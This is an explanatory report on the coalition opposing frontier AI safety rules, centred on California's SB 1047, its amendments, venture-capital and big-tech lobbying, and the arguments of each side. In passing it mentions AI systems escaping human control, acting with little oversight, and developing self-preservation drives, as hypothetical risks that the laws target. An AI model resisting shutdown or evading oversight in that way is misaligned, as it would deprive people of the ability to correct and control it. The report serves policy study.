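# The Coalition Against Frontier AI Safety Regulation: Its Members, Shared Arguments and Divisions

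## The disputed safety rules and the meaning of "coalition"

Since 2023, American legislators have tried to write laws to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. These frontier safety rules require developers to assess, disclose or reduce the risk that, for example, a model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. Their opponents have included venture capital firms, large technology companies, free-market think tanks, programmers who publish their models openly, academics who doubt the danger, and people whose main worry is competition with China. Civil-liberties groups and researchers who study discrimination and surveillance have made some of the same objections, often while asking for different or stricter rules. Commentators sometimes treat all these groups as one coalition against "doomers". Whether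 they formed one depends on what each opposed and on what "coalition" means.

### From the pause letter to SB 1047

The first demands came in public statements and testimony rather than bills. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), and it angered researchers who thought it neglected harms that AI companies were already causing. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit,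 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That same month Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models.

California's SB 1047 was a narrower proposal. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it with three sponsoring organisations, including the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted both open letters in its analysis of the bill, but said that SB 1047 would not create a licensing regime or ban any model for its size alone. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, records votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate at the end of August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. It is the best example of what the opponents were fighting because it was detailed and, as the legislative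 trackers at MultiState noted in June 2024, the AI industry watched it more closely than any other California bill that year.

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. By the Assembly committee's estimate, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of that computing power. The duties on developers all concerned "critical harm", which meant any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative of it caused or materially enabled it:

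- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
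- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, have the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records that would let a third party repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

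The Attorney General could sue over violations. A first violation could bring a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

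Several well-known objections concern earlier drafts, so the table compares the final text with the March version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed and the June version that the Assembly committee proposed.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | As in June |
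| Standard of safety | Exemption for developers able to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk; no exemption | "Reasonable care" |
| Outside audits | Voluntary | Mandatory from 2028 | Mandatory, yearly from 2026 |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement; perjury clause gone |
| Supervision | New Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a five-member board | Existing state agency and a nine-member board |
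| Basis of civil penalties | Development cost without labour | Development cost without labour | Computing cost, and only after harm or imminent threat |

The California Chamber of Commerce, for instance, complained that to qualify for an exemption, a developer had to show before training that a model would lack hazardous capabilities, which only training and testing could show. The Chamber concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. This was an overstatement, because a developer without the exemption could still train the model under the bill's safeguards. But the complaint was strong enough that the committee abolished the exemption in June. The threat of perjury charges remained until August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains that Wiener's amendments of 15 August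 removed the threat and abolished the Frontier Model Division.

The shutdown requirement also changed. The March draft called for what the Senate committee described as a "kill switch", and people who work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify, asked how a developer could switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text required a developer to be able to stop only its own training runs and the models and derivatives it controlled. In the 2025 version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended, California's next frontier bill, SB 53, only required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

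The amendments left one difficulty unresolved, as the Assembly committee acknowledged. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can change the model's behaviour with very little data. Under the June version, whoever fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, and until then the original developer remained responsible. The committee compared leaked and possibly unreliable figures for GPT-4, which put its training data at 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens, begin to alter a model's behaviour. The original developer would thus have had to vouch for its model even after modifications far larger than those known to matter, which the committee doubted was possible. The August text exempted people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning and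 limited the original developer's liability to harms that its own model had caused or materially enabled. Neither change made it easier for developers to foresee what others would do with a published model.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Existential risk usually means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bristow and colleagues point out that AI ethics researchers also use "existential" for threats to particular people or communities, so two speakers can both say they care about existential risk and mean different things.

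A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI may cause catastrophe. The word is mostly hostile, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, classes both it and "accelerationist" as name-calling. Accelerationists think slowing AI down is itself harmful. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe them as seeing AI as a leap for civilisation and regulation as a premature threat to innovation and national advantage. Their example is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the investor Marc Andreessen published in 2023.

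The political scientist Maarten Hajer, writing about environmental policy in the 1990s, used "discourse coalition" for actors who repeat the same arguments without necessarily sharing interests, beliefs or plans. Reading what people wrote is enough to establish that such a coalition exists.

The label "Bootleggers and Baptists" requires more evidence. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983 for an alliance in which some argue from principle and others profit from the same policy. In his example, Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted it because closed shops sent them customers. The two groups never had to meet. Andreessen has used the phrase to criticize supporters of AI regulation, but it can describe opponents just as well. A scientist who believes in open publication and a company that would save on compliance may object to the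 same clause. Whether they form the kind of alliance Yandle described depends on who gains and by how much, and their arguments alone are not enough to establish that.

### How many sides there are

Bristow and colleagues argue against sorting everyone who worries about AI into an "Ethics" camp, concerned with bias, surveillance and labour, and an "Alignment" camp, concerned with extinction. Talk of an "anti-doomer" camp rests on a similar assumption, that opinion on AI has two sides. They find that the Ethics and Alignment camps do disagree about how likely it is that anyone will build an AI that nobody can control, but both want robust regulation and back many of the same proposals. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether open models are dangerous, and whether there is a global race to build the most advanced systems, and their answers to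 one question do not determine their answers to the others. The paper names many further groups, including accelerationists, startup investors, open-source developers, libertarians and large technology companies. It is an argued review of published views, so it does not measure how many people hold each combination.

Survey evidence also shows more than two groups among the general public. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) used a 2024 national sample of 5,255 Americans and found that 43 percent were concerned pragmatists, 29 percent were extremely alarmed, 17.5 percent were moderate sceptics and 11 percent were ambivalent. The moderate sceptics combined moderate concern with high distrust of AI, which makes them unlikely to join a campaign against regulating AI companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev count three camps (believers in existential risk, accelerationists and critical scholars),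 but they chose the three in advance and read one text for each, so their study doesn't show that there are three.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts points the other way. He found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and expected to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The sample is small, and only a tenth of the people he contacted replied. The clusters also overlap. While 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

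Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, help explain why findings differ between studies. They used language models to extract the arguments about AI's risks that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to see whether one person could hold both. Among these guests, existential risk was largely a two-sided subject, with 82 percent of the pairs contradicting each other, compared with 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on AI and human relationships.

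The optimists gave different reasons for their view. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others argued that AI would lack the drives that make an agent dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved. The study sorted each side's reasoning into more than thirty causal mechanisms. Disagreements over cause and effect and over forecasts made up about two-thirds of the underlying disputes on existential risk, while disagreements over what is desirable made up about a ninth.

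The idea of two camps has some merit when the question is whether AI might escape human control, but it is a poor guide to who will oppose a law. Someone can think extinction is far-fetched and still want strict regulation, which is how Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the critical scholars. Someone can also take the danger seriously and object to a threshold, an audit rule or a penalty.

### Three tests of membership

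It makes more sense, then, to ask about each group separately, and to ask three things:

1. Did it formally oppose a rule, for example by registering its opposition or signing a letter?
2. Did it supply arguments that opponents used?
3. Did it coordinate with other opponents, or take money from them?

Public records often settle whether a group passes the first test. The Assembly committee's June 2024 list names the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 1047, along with the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. The last two are not known for views on superintelligence, and formal opposition is evidence of little beyond a group's position on a bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that objected to the text, appears on the same list under "support if amended", so it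 did not pass the first test at that date.

A group can pass the second test without meaning to help anyone, and even while wanting the opposite law. The third test requires the most concrete evidence, such as payments, joint letters or shared staff.

AI ethics critics show that a group can pass one test and fail another. Bristow and colleagues report that some of these critics want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. One supposed benefit is red tape that protects large firms from competitors. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, similarly told the legislature that SB 1047 would entrench the largest incumbents, so the critics pass the second test. They fail the first for that bill as of June 2024, when its registered opponents included no AI ethics organisation. Sharing an argument with a trade group is not enough to pass the third.

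## Venture capital and "little tech"

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, lose money on many of them, and depend on the few that grow very large or are bought by a bigger company. Rules that make it harder for startups to grow therefore threaten their income. The most prominent venture capital opponent of frontier safety rules was Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In a letter to Senator Wiener about SB 1047, a16z (2024) reported holdings in nearly 100 companies that develop AI. Its main argument was that safety rules would shield the largest AI companies from competition with the smallest, whatever lawmakers intended.

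### How rules could favour large companies

Andreessen (2023) made this argument in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. He described AI as a technology that people own and control, and killer robots as something from the movies. He cast the people who wanted regulation as Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, and SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his conclusion that the bootleggers usually win. The result is regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

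A month later Andreessen said in an interview that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", open only to those with large teams of lawyers and compliance staff. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate A.I.*, reports that Andreessen cited as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that lawyers and lobbyists had largely written the law and that the biggest banks stayed as powerful as before. His firm declined to say which AI companies he meant.

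Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A safety protocol, an audit and a legal opinion cost a small company almost as much as they cost a large one. Suppose they cost $2 million a year. That is 10% of the budget of a startup that spends $20 million a year, but only 0.01% for a company that spends $20 billion. If the rule also discourages new rivals, the large company may come out ahead, which gives it a selfish reason to welcome regulation.

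The argument that fixed compliance costs hurt startups more than incumbents only works if the rule covers small companies. If a law exempts them, only incumbents pay the fixed cost, and startups gain an advantage. The investors therefore had to show either that SB 1047 would cover startups or that it would harm them without covering them.

In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) turned the argument into a general political programme. Andreessen and Horowitz used "little tech" to mean startups, as opposed to "Big Tech" incumbents. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and attributed it partly to startups not lobbying in Washington as large companies do. They promised to support politicians who supported little tech and oppose those who opposed it, regardless of party. Only one of their six complaints about the government was about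 AI. Others concerned cryptocurrency, a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, and regulators who stopped large companies from buying startups.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf saw the agenda as a list of what a venture fund needs. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) argued that the firm wanted government to leave its AI and cryptocurrency companies alone and also to buy from them, and that it opposed Big Tech only where Big Tech competed with its investments. The firm's complaint about acquisitions supports his argument, because when Google buys a startup, the startup's investors make money, but Google gets bigger and has one fewer rival. A self-interested argument can still be correct, however, and Karpf did not examine whether the firm's argument about fixed costs holds for AI safety rules.

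### Accelerationism

Andreessen's beliefs about AI would also give him reason to oppose safety rules that cost startups nothing. In the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". On this view, a year's delay to a cure that AI would have found kills everyone who dies of the disease that year. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he thought that a focus on regulation and harm could deprive the world of breakthroughs on the scale of vaccines and electricity, and he listed "tech ethics" among his enemies.

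The manifesto has much in common with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible and trust markets and competition more than central control to deal with its dangers. The movement's name parodies effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom prioritize AI safety. Andreessen named e/acc's pseudonymous founder, "Beff Jezos", among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

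*Fortune*'s reviewer objected that Andreessen counted the lives AI might save but not those it might end, and asked who was calling for a slowdown in medicine. Andreessen's argument is particularly weak against SB 1047, which would not have covered a medical model unless it was among the largest and most expensive in the world. It is stronger against a general pause, which might delay general-purpose systems that could speed up research in many fields.

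The accelerationist and competition arguments lead to different policies. Someone who cares only about startups could accept strict rules for Google and OpenAI, but an accelerationist could not. Andreessen took the accelerationist side in *Why AI will save the world*, concluding that big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, so long as they do not capture their regulators, and that the greatest risk was China winning the AI race. The firm's financial interest is a third motive, and it best explains the parts of the agenda that have nothing to do with AI, such as the capital gains tax. All three motives gave the firm reason to oppose SB 1047, so its opposition doesn't show which mattered most.

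### Which startups SB 1047 would have covered

The investors' campaign became public in June 2024, when a16z partner Anjney Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" on innovation and "blatant regulatory capture". *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) predicted that most startups would have to move to friendlier states or countries. Two days later Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, sent legislators a letter signed by more than 140 AI startup founders. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) noted that about half the companies Y Combinator supported worked on AI. The National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade group, joined the campaign in August.

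The trade group's figures suggest that very few startups could have trained a covered model. NVCA (2024) told the Assembly that over 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020. That is an average of $38 million each for all purposes over more than four years, while the bill's threshold was $100 million in computing power for a single model. The typical startup raised even less, because a few companies that raised billions pull up the average.

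In its letter to Wiener, a16z claimed the opposite, that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million. Its evidence was that many startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million from investors. But a company can raise that much without spending it all on one model, and a16z named no startup that had spent that much on one. It did name three models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, that had passed or probably passed 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the bill's threshold for new models. It also cited a report about OpenAI to show that well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers, though its own policy staff later named OpenAI among the giants that startups have to compete with.

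A few startups did have that kind of money. Elon Musk's company xAI named a16z among the investors in its $6 billion funding round of May 2024. A company that can raise that much can afford an audit, so xAI is a poor example of a small firm that fixed costs would put out of business.

The firm also argued that the threshold would soon catch many more companies. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, developers who had reached 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. Midha added that as algorithms improved and computing became cheaper, small developers would be caught too. This was a good objection to a threshold based on operations alone, but from June the bill also required a training cost of over $100 million. A model trained with 10^26 operations would therefore no longer be covered once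 that much computing cost less than $100 million. Midha replied that nobody knew whether training costs should include salaries, data or earlier failed runs. The final text answered most of this objection by counting only the computing power, at market prices.

In 2025 Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argued on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*a16z on Protecting Little Tech*) that revenue was a better test than training costs of who could afford to comply with regulation. He said a technical colleague had told him that every model now costs $100 million to build. He also worried that New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, might add up the costs of several models, so that a startup would count as a large developer after training four $25 million models. New York has since moved toward a revenue test. The law that takes effect in January 2027 covers developers with over $500 million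 in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Perault also objected to the reassurance that such laws would affect only five to fifteen companies. He said this was what a16z feared most, because it wanted a founder with ten engineers to be able to build at the frontier, and a law written for a few giants would help keep the market limited to them. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, replied that the cost of training already limits the frontier to three to ten companies. Perault accepted that the natural barriers were high but saw no reason to add another. How much a law adds to those barriers depends on what it requires. If compliance with SB 1047 had cost $2 million, it would have added 2 percent to the cost of the cheapest covered model, which would hardly have determined whether a startup could compete.

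Large AI companies' objections to SB 1047 also weaken the claim that the bill was a gift to incumbents. In a letter to Wiener, a16z said that "nearly every major developer and investor" in AI had concerns about the bill, and OpenAI wrote a letter against it. This does not refute the fixed-cost argument, since a law can protect large companies that dislike it. But in this case OpenAI did not act like the bootleggers in Andreessen's story, who lobby for regulation.

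### What might have happened to the other startups

Most startups adapt or pay to use models that others have made, rather than training frontier models themselves. The letters described several ways SB 1047 could have harmed these companies as well.

a16z said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This was wrong for ordinary fine-tuning, because the original developer stayed responsible for models fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. That much computing would cost about $30 million at the price implied by the bill's two thresholds.

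The threat of prison attracted the most attention. Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) pointed out that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong prediction made in good faith is not perjury. He was right about the law, but a16z reasonably replied that company officers would have to swear to vague estimates of how likely and how large a catastrophe might be, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the documents less informative. The firm asked him to reconsider the perjury clause, and his amendments removed it thirteen days later.

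NVCA's August letter also warned of imprisonment, but it quoted a requirement the Assembly committee had removed in June, that developers "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities. When NVCA asked Newsom for a veto in September, it no longer mentioned criminal penalties and cited compliance costs, liability and the loss of investment.

On civil liability, Wiener argued that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whatever the developer's size, and that SB 1047 added only a narrow power for the Attorney General. The firm replied that contracts between software companies and their users often block claims for purely financial losses, and that orders to shut down or delete a model went well beyond existing law. Both objections are fair, but the new liability would have fallen on the developers of covered models. It would have affected a startup indirectly if the startup's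 supplier raised prices or restricted what customers could do.

Startups could also have lost access to models. The firm warned that businesses relying on a covered model might suddenly lose it if the Attorney General had it shut down. Companies might also have stopped publishing the open-weight models that startups adapt. As a precedent, a16z cited Meta's recent decision to withhold a new AI model from the European Union because of EU regulations. According to Wiener, no model available in July 2024 had passed 10^26 operations, so startups would have kept the models they were already using and risked losing only the next generation. Loss of access was the most plausible way for the bill to harm small companies, but neither side could say how likely it was, because it depended on decisions by Meta and a few other companies.

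Another prediction was that investment would leave California. Wiener replied that moving would be pointless because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, as California's privacy law does. The firm answered that the text contained no such condition. It argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so developers could escape the bill by leaving. It cited statistics to show that California was already losing ground, including a fall in technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose in 2023, but these don't show how companies would respond to a rule that few of them would have to follow. The investors also didn't mention that the bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster with cheap access for startups and researchers, which Senator Wiener's office describes in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

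In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused a16z of repeating falsehoods, including Midha's claim that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for anything hazardous. No version of the bill required this. Lovely also objected to the claim that the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI, because Wiener had said it never applied to copies outside the developer's control. The firm had a better case on this point than Lovely allowed. It argued that the July text exempted such copies only if they had been modified. The final text exempted unmodified copies too.

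### "Regulate use, not development"

Wiener complained that neither a16z nor Y Combinator had proposed another way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Midha's answer had been "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that the state should pursue people who misuse AI and leave the models alone. By 2025 a16z had turned this into the formula "regulate use, not development". In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault complained that people hear only "not development" and conclude that the firm wants no regulation. He argued that a16z would lose money if harmful products turned the public against AI, because its funds run for ten years.

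In the two 2025 interviews, Perault and Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, supported or were open to the following:

- enforcement of consumer-protection, civil-rights and criminal law against people who break it with AI, with more money and technical staff for the enforcers
- new laws where the old ones leave a gap, such as a Colorado proposal to state explicitly that using AI to violate the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal
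- a short "model facts" sheet for users, giving for example the date at which a model's training data ends
- thresholds based on revenue, if a law is meant to single out large companies
- federal leadership on how companies develop models, while states police harmful conduct within their borders.

They opposed licences, mandatory audits and impact assessments. Perault also thought many transparency rules, including a duty to forecast safety risks, would violate the First Amendment because they would force companies to publish speculative or controversial statements. He doubted that publishing a safety protocol prevents many accidents.

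Labenz objected that some harms are too large to address with penalties afterwards. A fine would not remedy a laboratory accident that started a pandemic and killed ten million people, he said, and an AI company could cause comparable harm with a system it never releases. Perault answered that even after COVID the United States had not made dangerous virus research illegal, because the same research helps to prevent pandemics, though he admitted that he did not know the field. American law does restrict some of this research in advance. For example, a laboratory has to register with the federal government before it may hold the Ebola virus. Biology is therefore a better precedent for rules on frontier development than Perault supposed.

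The formula is also hard to apply to one of SB 1047's critical harms, grave damage by a model acting with little human oversight, because there may be no criminal user to prosecute. When an interviewer asked whether new capabilities might one day make rules on use insufficient, Perault said this was "conceivable" and that existing law was a starting point but probably not all that would be needed. His position is more moderate than that of Midha, who a year earlier had dismissed the safety concerns as largely science fiction.

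### Influence in Washington

The firm's leaders describe their move into politics as a reaction to the Biden administration. McCune says officials at one meeting expected only two or three companies to compete in AI and wanted to control them tightly. Andreessen had donated to Democrats for years. He became a close ally of Donald Trump after he felt snubbed at the White House in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025).

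After Trump returned to office, Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, became a senior White House adviser on AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he and David Sacks, Trump's "AI czar", produced the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025. McCune welcomed the plan because he thought it put winning first, while Biden's policy had put safety first. Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026) interviewed current and former aides for *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*. They report that by February 2026, senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called McCune about AI policy before they called any other outsider.

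In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of a16z, cites Bloomberg's reporting that the firm helped shape the order's contents. It also cites one anonymous former White House official, who may be exaggerating, as saying that McCune could veto any proposal on AI. The order itself is better evidence of influence, since it came after the firm had lobbied for months for a federal ban on state AI regulation.

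Some of these connections weakened in 2026. Krishnan announced in June that he was leaving, although Sacks said he would continue to advise the White House from outside. Sacks also withdrew from daily work, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence passing to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

### Stakes in large companies and the alliance with Microsoft

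Andreessen Horowitz speaks for little tech but also has interests in big companies. In 2023, when Andreessen accused big companies of wanting a cartel, he sat on the board of Meta, in which he had been an early investor. His firm also had a stake in xAI, which was trying to build frontier models. A law that restrained only the leading developers might help most of the startups in the firm's portfolio but hurt its most valuable holdings. A policy of "regulate use, not development" would spare all of them, so the firm has a financial reason to prefer it to a well-drawn exemption for small companies.

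In November 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement, *AI for startups*, with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, the chief executive and president of Microsoft (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that Little Tech and Big Tech could work together on policy. They wanted governments to regulate AI only where the benefits exceeded the costs, including the burden on startups, and to focus on people who misuse the technology. They also asked governments to protect open-source AI, provide public data for training, buy more from startups, and ensure that copyright law lets machines learn from published work.

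McKay (2024), in *Microsoft and a16z Propose Joint Public Policy Ideas for AI Startups*, was surprised by the partnership but thought it powerful because it bridged a division in the industry. Startups need computing power, Microsoft sells it, and both wanted fewer rules on models. But Microsoft was also one of the seven companies that negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the Biden White House in 2023, and Perault later cited those negotiations as proof that startups were not represented. In the joint statement, Microsoft described its infrastructure spending as something only a company of its size could afford. The statement omits the charge that large companies use regulation against small ones, which Andreessen and Horowitz had made central to their agenda four months earlier.

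## Large companies, trade associations and free-market think tanks

In May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, Politico reported that IBM and Meta were leading a "loosely coordinated campaign" in Washington against strict safety rules for advanced AI. The other members included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. The members had different reasons for making these arguments and wanted different things from Congress.

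### How closely the members worked together

In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development and had over 50 founding members. The alliance publicly criticised SB 1047 in May 2024 and later supported a veto. The AI Alliance (2025) also wrote to New York's legislative leaders to oppose the RAISE Act. IBM also worked with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. IBM's *Educational Capitol Hill Briefing on AI Competition and Innovation* announces an event the two held for policymakers on the benefits of open-source AI.

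The evidence about the others is weaker. The founding members the alliance named at its launch include Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel, but not Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz or any Koch organisation. They also include NASA, CERN and Yale University, so membership is little indication of a founder's view of frontier safety rules.

Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* lists IBM and Andreessen Horowitz as clients of the same lobbyist, Bruce Mehlman. This connects the two firms, but such connections are common. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025 and 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings, an average of 1.7 clients per lobbyist.

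Koch's network had taken its position a year before Politico's report. Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group he founded with his brother David, opposed AI licences in May 2023, in the week that Sam Altman proposed them to the Senate. Its *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* made the same fixed-cost argument as Andreessen, and added that startups would avoid growing past the size at which the rules applied. The group also feared that the government would use licensing to control speech, for example by refusing a licence to a conservative chatbot. It had already made much the same objection to licences for social media companies, so the objection did not originate with IBM or Meta.

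"Loosely coordinated" is a fair description if it means one documented partnership, between IBM and Meta, and several organisations around it that make similar arguments and share some contacts. Politico's report is not evidence of a common plan or budget.

The campaign's members had many lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady count 91 for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in 2025, more than for any other client. They count 55 for Meta, 42 for Andreessen Horowitz, 41 for IBM and 28 for Nvidia. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings of lobbyist and client. But the figures also include 51 lobbyists for Intuit, which makes tax software, and they cover lobbying on data centres and self-driving cars. They don't show what the lobbyists asked for.

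### The change of tone in Congress

Politico credited the campaign with changing minds. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. By May 2024, when he was co-chairing the House task force on AI, he accepted that "maybe we should be scared" but said he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" before he would legislate.

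His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, had been talking with IBM and its allies for months. In April 2024 he called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". He thought that his colleagues had become more realistic and that AI's dangers, though serious, did not include "an army of evil robots".

Lobbying may well have contributed to this, but the only evidence is the order of events. A legislator might ask Lieu's question without a lobbyist's help. Obernolte was describing a change in his colleagues, not in himself. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, gave Politico another explanation, that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned about the models.

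Obernolte also continued to pursue frontier regulation. The task force published its final report in December 2024, and IBM, OpenAI and an advocacy group founded by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI praised it, according to the Revolving Door Project. The report treated federal preemption, meaning national law overriding state laws, as a possibility to study. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that combined frontier regulation with preemption. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about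 the dangers.

In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Obernolte had rejected licences in 2024, but his sponsorship of audits two years later shows that IBM and its allies had not persuaded him that frontier models need no rules.

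### Meta, IBM and Nvidia

From February 2023 Meta published the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to theirs. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan 2026), Llama gave Meta influence over the AI industry even as its rivals earned more from their models. A rule that makes developers answer for later misuse burdens Meta more than its rivals, because OpenAI can monitor its customers and cut off one who is misusing a model, but Meta can do neither once someone has downloaded a copy.

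In a five-page letter to Senator Wiener, Meta vice president Rob Sherman complained that SB 1047 would place "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also said that no benchmarks existed for the bill's safety tests and that governments and companies were still working out which ones to use. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open-source releases or cover startups.

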